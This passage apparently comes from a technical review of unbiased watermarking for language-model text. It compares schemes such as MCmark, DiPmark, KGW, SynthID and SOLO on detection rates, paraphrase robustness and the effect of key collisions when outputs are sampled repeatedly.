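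MCmark keeps the average distribution unchanged but replaces the two lists with a larger number of segments. At each step, it splits the vocabulary into l equal segments and uses the key to select one at random. It multiplies the selected segment's total probability by l, capped at 1. Any remaining probability goes to segments that originally held more than 1/l, in proportion to their excess.

If two segments have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 and the key selects the first, the probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4. If it selects the second, they become 0 and 1. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.7, but the next token falls in the selected segment 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in unmarked text.

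With ten segments, a token in unmarked text has a 10 percent chance of falling in the selected segment. The probability of this happening five times in a row is 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 32 for two segments. Watermarked tokens always fall in the selected segment if the model spreads its probability evenly over the ten segments, but their hit rate stays close to chance if one token holds almost all the probability.

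Chen and colleagues calculate how often a watermarked token falls outside the favoured part of the vocabulary, assuming that the red list's total probability is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. They get 26 percent for DiPmark at α = 0.4 and 25 percent for both γ-reweight and MCmark with two segments, so MCmark's large improvement must come mainly from using more segments. Too many segments weaken the signal, because most then contain hardly any likely tokens. In UWbench, detection falls from 97.1 percent with 10 segments to 92.2 percent with 100.

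MCmark with 10 segments matches KGW at δ = 2 in detection, and its summaries have a perplexity of 6.39, the same as the unmarked model's. It also withstands light editing well, but after 30 percent of the text is replaced, the detection rate is 39 percent for MCmark and 62 percent for KGW at δ = 2.

Another method applies an existing rule several times, each time to the previous result and with a different secret key. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Ensemble Framework for Unbiased Language Model Watermarking*, prove that the result remains unbiased if the keys are independent. For DiPmark at α = 0.4, with 250 tokens and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the detection rate rose from 50 percent with one key to 75 percent with five. It was 71 percent with ten keys, because fewer tokens are green under every key as more keys are added. Doubling the length to 500 tokens raised the single-key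 rate to 80 percent, a slightly larger gain than from adding keys.

Yihan Wu and Heng Huang co-authored the DiPmark, UWbench, MCmark and ensemble papers, so the same group designed both MCmark and the benchmark on which it performs so well. The group's results are unfavourable to its earlier scheme, DiPmark, which makes a general bias towards its own work less likely. But another group needs to confirm MCmark's advantage over KGW.

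The TextSeal paper from Meta (Sander et al., 2026) cites a large 2025 comparison by Fernandez and colleagues in which Gumbel-max balanced detectability and quality better than KGW, DiPmark and SynthID, the unbiased scheme that Google uses in Gemini. Sander and colleagues therefore test TextSeal only against Gumbel-max and SynthID, and report no new figures for DiPmark or KGW.

TextSeal's detector also recovers some of the information that Hu et al.'s method gets from the model. It runs a smaller or compressed model over the text to estimate the entropy at each token, and gives more weight to tokens with higher entropy. Sander and colleagues report that this clearly improves on unweighted detection, but it requires an extra model run that detection with DiPmark or KGW doesn't need.

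### Paraphrasing

Paraphrasing a whole text defeats almost every scheme in UWbench. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the detectors found 0.4 percent of paraphrased DiPmark texts at α = 0.4, 1.4 percent of KGW texts at δ = 2 and 5.1 percent of MCmark texts with 10 segments. The first two rates are about what chance would produce. Unigram was the exception, with a detection rate between 35 and 59 percent, depending on the watermark's strength. It is a biased relative of KGW that uses one fixed green list, so changes to neighbouring words do not alter a token's colour.

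Results vary greatly with the type of paraphrase. In the DiPmark paper, the AUC stayed at 0.95 when paraphrasing changed 20 percent of the tokens. With the same paraphrasing model and a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the ensemble paper by Wu and colleagues detected 22 percent of SynthID texts, while UWbench detected 0.5 percent. UWbench also found that detection results varied about four times as much after paraphrasing as after random replacement of 30 percent of the tokens, and it describes random replacement as the more reliable test for ranking schemes.

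## How far the distortion-free guarantee reaches: the debate since 2024

Single-text unbiasedness covers only one output under a random key, but a provider uses one secret key for millions of outputs, and users often repeat questions. Since 2024 researchers have debated how much of the guarantee holds when outputs share a key.

### The guarantee for many outputs

Hu and colleagues defined a stronger property in their original paper. They call a watermark n-shot-undetectable if n outputs for the same prompt have the same joint distribution as n outputs of the unmarked model. For any texts x₁ to xₙ, this means

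P(x₁) · … · P(xₙ) = average over keys k of P_k(x₁) · … · P_k(xₙ),

where P_k is the distribution under key k. With n = 1, this is single-text unbiasedness. If it holds for every n, the watermark has many-text unbiasedness, and no user without the key can detect it, whatever their computing power.

Hu and colleagues prove that a context history achieves n-shot undetectability for every n, as long as the provider never clears it. The software then never reuses a code, even across outputs, so all codes are independent. If the provider clears the history after every output, only the one-shot guarantee remains. Clearing it after every batch of b outputs gives b-shot undetectability.

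The storage required grows with n. A million outputs of 500 tokens each could add as many as 500 million context windows to the record, which would take about 16 gigabytes at 32 bytes per window. A large provider could store that much, but all its servers would have to consult the same record before generating each token.

### Key collisions

The main challenge came from the same research group, in a 2024 paper on key collisions co-written by Zhengmian Hu and Yihan Wu, who were first authors on the two original papers. Wu and colleagues distinguish three levels of guarantee. They call a watermark "step-wise" distortion-free if it is unbiased for a single token, "weakly" distortion-free if it is unbiased for a single text, and "strongly" distortion-free if it is unbiased for any number of texts. They show that existing unbiased schemes, as normally used, are weakly but not strongly distortion-free.

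The cause is key collision, the reuse of the same secret key and context window. Wu and colleagues argue that collisions are inevitable because one secret key yields a finite number of codes. A five-token window and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow about 3 × 10²³ combinations, but collisions occur long before these run out because texts repeat. If a user asks the same question twice, the first token of both answers has the same window and so the same code. With Gumbel-max, a user who asks for a different answer may get the same one again.

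A provider could switch between several secret keys, but the detector would then have to try all of them. If each test has a false positive rate of p, the overall rate for M independent keys is 1 − (1 − p)^M. For p = 0.001 and M = 1,000, this is 63 percent.

The provider can restore the original false-positive rate by making each test stricter. With 1,000 keys, the p-value must fall to about one in a million, which raises the threshold of a z-test from 3.1 to 4.8 standard deviations. Because the z-score grows with the square root of the length, a text then needs about 2.4 times as many tokens. Collisions still occur with this many keys. If the provider picks one of the 1,000 at random for each request, a user has an even chance of getting the same key twice after 38 requests. Adding more keys delays collisions, but the detector must then run more tests, each with a stricter threshold.

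### Why repetition exposes the watermark

Every detectable watermark changes the model's distribution under at least some fixed keys, and repeated sampling under such a key reveals the change.

The guarantee fails for as few as two outputs if they use the same code. Suppose a token has probability p in the model and probability q under a particular code, where the average of q over all codes is p. The chance that two outputs with the same code both contain this token is the average of q², which equals p² plus the variance of q. In unmarked text, the chance is p². These chances are equal only if q is the same under every code, in which case there is no watermark.

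Wu and colleagues give a more general proof in UWbench. They measure the overlap between the marked and unmarked distributions with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and multiplies across independent samples. If the coefficient is 0.99 for one output, it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, for 500 outputs, which makes the two sources almost perfectly distinguishable.

These proofs do not contradict Hu and colleagues, because the proofs assume that outputs reuse codes, which a permanent context history prevents. The abstract of UWbench claims more broadly that no watermark stays unbiased over unlimited queries, but its proof covers only independent outputs under a fixed key. The 2024 paper explicitly leaves open the possibility of a scheme with an unlimited supply of keys.

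The table applies the argument to the earlier three-token model, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. As before, the shift is the average total variation distance from the model.

| Rule | Average shift under one code | Chance that two outputs with the same code pick the same token |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0 | 38% |
| Beta-watermark at β = 0.2 | 0.26 | 49% |
| DiPmark at α = 0.4 | 0.37 | 59% |
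| γ-reweight | 0.43 | 68% |
| δ-reweight or Gumbel-max | 0.62 | 100% |

### Less drift for less signal

The 2024 paper introduces the beta-watermark to reduce the shift under a fixed code. Its multipliers of 2β and 2(1 − β) for the two halves of the line make it equivalent to using γ-reweight with probability 1 − 2β and the unmarked model otherwise. The shift is therefore 1 − 2β times as large as under γ-reweight, and at β = 0.5 the watermark disappears.

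Wu and colleagues generated 100 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, they took the absolute difference between the average scores of the marked and unmarked outputs, then averaged these differences over prompts. Two unmarked runs also differ by chance, so their gap serves as the baseline. For BLEU, the baseline was 0.77, compared with 1.24 for γ-reweight, 1.03 for β = 0.1 and 0.86 for β = 0.3. In a separate test on free text, detection at a 1 percent false positive rate fell from 94.7 percent for γ-reweight to 89.1 percent at β = 0.1 and 40.7 percent at β = 0.3. Setting β to 0.1 thus removes almost half of the gap above the baseline with a modest loss of detection, while 0.3 removes most of it but leaves a weak watermark.

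UWbench later repeated the drift test with fewer prompts and more outputs, taking 1,000 for each of ten prompts. The table compares the two tests, with all values given as gaps from the unmarked model. The first row shows the gap between two unmarked runs.

| Method | BLEU gap, 2024 test | BLEU gap, UWbench | Summary perplexity gap, UWbench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
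| γ-reweight | 1.24 | 1.90 | 0.16 |
| DiPmark at α = 0.4 | not tested | 1.66 | 0.18 |
| KGW at δ = 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| KGW at δ = 1 | 1.47 | 1.14 | 0.41 |
| KGW at δ = 2 | 3.78 | 2.00 | 1.94 |
| Gumbel-max | 5.64 | not tested | not tested |

On translations in UWbench, γ-reweight and DiPmark drifted almost as far as KGW at δ = 2, and much further than KGW at δ = 0.5. Their summaries had about the same perplexity as the unmarked model's, while perplexity under KGW at δ = 2 was far higher. However, perplexity misses some changes in the summaries. The ROUGE-1 gap was 0.0017 between unmarked runs, 0.0081 for γ-reweight and 0.0199 for KGW at δ = 2.

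Equal gaps can have different causes, because the measure treats rises and falls in score alike. In the quality tests with one output per prompt, KGW at δ = 2 made translations worse on average and γ-reweight did not. The gap of 1.9 for γ-reweight is therefore probably due to a key that happens to make good translations more likely for some sentences and poor ones more likely for others. With only ten prompts, the exact size of these effects is uncertain, and γ-reweight's advantage over KGW at δ = 2 was much larger in the 2024 test.

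### The cost of a permanent history

If reused codes cause the problem, the obvious solution is the permanent history that Hu and colleagues described. *AUTOMARK* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026), a study in which AI agents designed new watermarks, explains why providers cannot rely on it. The study keeps a history within a single request. If the history covered all requests, more and more windows would already be in it, and in the limit the software would stop applying the watermark.

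If the provider clears the history, codes can repeat and outputs drift from the model's distribution, but keeping the history gradually removes the watermark. Common phrases would lose it first, so the second person to ask a popular question would already get a response with an unwatermarked opening. The detector has no way to identify which tokens to exclude.

Gloaguen and colleagues therefore consider the unbiasedness proof insufficient evidence of quality, so they also generate 100 replies to each of ten prompts and measure how similar the replies are.

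As a compromise, Google's SynthID uses a history that covers a chosen number of recent responses. *SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google sets this number to one because stronger guarantees make the watermark harder to detect. It also cites Gloaguen and others (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2025), who found that ordinary users can detect schemes with a context history.

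### Several answers to one request

Repetition is routine in applications that sample several answers and compare them. Some take a majority vote, and others treat disagreement as a sign of model uncertainty. Both methods assume that the answers are independent.

Guo and colleagues tested this with the Gumbel-max watermark in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The watermark uses a four-token window and clears its history after each response. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, trivia questions and sampled ten short answers to each. All ten were identical for 99.9 percent of the questions, compared with 36 percent without the watermark. The accuracy of the majority answer fell only from 57.1 to 54.7 percent, but the level of agreement was no longer a useful measure of confidence. Its AUC for predicting whether the majority answer was correct fell from 0.83 to 0.50,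 the same as guessing.

Longer answers do not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose ten responses contain different reasoning but all have the same fixed phrase just before the answer, as happens when the application requires a set format. The four tokens before the answer are then identical in all ten, so every response uses the same code for the answer. Guo and colleagues call these points "template funnels". Adding a random string to each prompt helps only partly, because the fixed phrase before the answer stays the same.

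TextSeal switches randomly between two keys, which also only partly reduces the correlation between responses. Two responses use the same key with probability λ² + (1 − λ)², where λ is the chance of using the second key. The default λ = 0.1 leaves 82 percent of the correlation, and no value of λ can reduce it below half.

The provider can already make the ten responses fully independent by using a different key for each or by sharing one context history among them, but both methods weaken detection. Using ten keys raises the threshold for a 1 percent false positive rate from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations. With a shared history, only 53 percent of the scored tokens carried a watermark in a test on school mathematics problems with formatted answers.

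SOLO, the scheme that Guo and colleagues propose, keeps the shared history but changes the context window. The window consists of the last two tokens and two more tokens that a hash function selects from further back, one from 3 to 12 positions before the new token and one from 13 to 32. Different responses rarely agree on all four, so fewer windows are already in the history. In the same mathematics test, the share of watermarked tokens rose to 68 percent. The detection rates at a 1 percent false positive rate were:

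| Method | Independent responses | Texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| One key for all responses | no | 51.6% |
| A different key for each response | yes | 33.1% |
| Shared history, four-token window | yes | 28.6% |
| SOLO | yes | 37.1% |

Across 26 combinations of model, task and answer format, SOLO detected significantly more texts than separate keys in 21 and more than the ordinary shared history in 20. It detects fewer texts than a single key in this test, so independence still weakens the signal. The guarantee also applies only within a single request. If a user sends the same question in ten separate requests, all ten share the provider's key, and codes can repeat.

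Guo and colleagues did not test γ-reweight or DiPmark. Both methods keep some of the randomness in sampling, so ten identical answers should be less common. In the three-token example, γ-reweight produces about half as much excess agreement as Gumbel-max, and DiPmark at α = 0.4 produces about a third as much.

### The risk of a bad output

Mao, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Large Language Models*, object that an average over keys hides risk. Suppose the model gives a good token A a probability of 0.8 and a bad token B 0.2. One unbiased watermark always chooses A under 80 percent of keys and B under the rest. Another gives A a probability of 0.9 under half of the keys and 0.7 under the other half. Mao and colleagues argue that a cautious user would prefer the second, because no key makes B certain.

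Mao and colleagues propose a rule called STA-1, which uses KGW's green and red lists. The software draws a token from the model's own probabilities and keeps it if it is green. If it is red, the software draws again and keeps the second token, whatever its colour. In a vocabulary of two tokens, one green and one red, suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.8. Under STA-1, A's probability becomes 0.96 when it is green and 0.64 when it is red, which averages 0.8. Under γ-reweight, it becomes either 1 or 0.6. Mao and colleagues prove that when one token dominates, STA-1 has a lower variance across keys than γ-reweight and DiPmark.

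This difference does not affect a user who sees one output and does not know the key. The chance of B is 20 percent under each of these rules, as it is without a watermark. Single-text unbiasedness preserves the probability of every text, including bad ones, so it preserves the risk as well as the average.

The variance matters when several outputs share a code. Without a watermark, about one in five users who ask the same question would get B. With δ-reweight and a shared code, there is a 20 percent chance that all of them get B; otherwise they all get A, and asking again gives the same answer. The problem Mao and colleagues raise is therefore another consequence of key collisions, and STA-1 reduces it. In UWbench, STA-1 was about as detectable as DiPmark at α = 0.4, but its BLEU gap for repeated prompts was 0.84, about half of DiPmark's 1.66.

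### Probabilities and facts

*SAFESEAL* (May 2026) raises a different objection, that preserving probabilities does not ensure that facts are preserved. This is true, but it applies equally to sampling without a watermark. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle 10 percent of the time, it will do so at the same rate with an unbiased watermark, averaged over keys. A watermarked text may contain an error that one unmarked text lacks, but another unmarked text may contain the same error. Showing that the watermark causes errors therefore requires comparing error rates over many outputs and keys.

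The objection is stronger when a provider would otherwise not sample. Some applications always choose the most probable token to keep answers stable. An unbiased rule leaves such output unchanged, so it adds no signal. To make the watermark detectable, the provider has to sample randomly, which can produce factual errors that the application previously avoided.

### One output per user

Defenders of unbiased watermarks can accept the impossibility results and still claim that the watermarks preserve text quality. Hu and colleagues had already separated quality from unbiasedness across many texts in 2023. If each user reads only one answer, unbiasedness across many texts does not improve the expected quality of that answer.

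The argument also holds reasonably well for a provider that keeps one key for a long time, because the effects of individual codes largely cancel out across varied prompts, as they did in the quality tests.

The reply does not cover users who compare answers or ask for another attempt. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the share of questions with at least one correct answer among ten answers fell by up to 21.9 percentage points with vLLM's fixed key and changed by at most 1.1 points with SOLO.
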